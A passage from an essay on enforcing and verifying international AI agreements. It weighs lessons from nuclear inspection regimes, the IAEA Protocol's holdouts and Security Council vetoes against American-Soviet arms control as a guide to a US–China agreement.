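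Even if every violation were detected, states would still have to decide how to respond. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists enforcement among the subjects for future research. The nuclear record is discouraging here too, since Russia and China can veto any new Security Council measures against Iran. The states most likely to violate an AI agreement include two permanent members of the Council, which could veto measures against themselves.

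The sceptics are therefore largely right about inspection techniques. Their objections apply less to the political lessons, because a government that fears for its secrets or resents unequal treatment will react in much the same way whether inspectors take swipe samples or read network logs. A more serious limit on those lessons is that the Protocol's main holdouts are mostly middle powers without nuclear weapons, under pressure from stronger states. The first AI agreement would be between the United States and China, rivals of roughly equal standing, and American-Soviet arms control is a better guide to such an agreement. The Protocol's history would become more relevant later, if both countries had accepted inspections and wanted everyone else to do the same.
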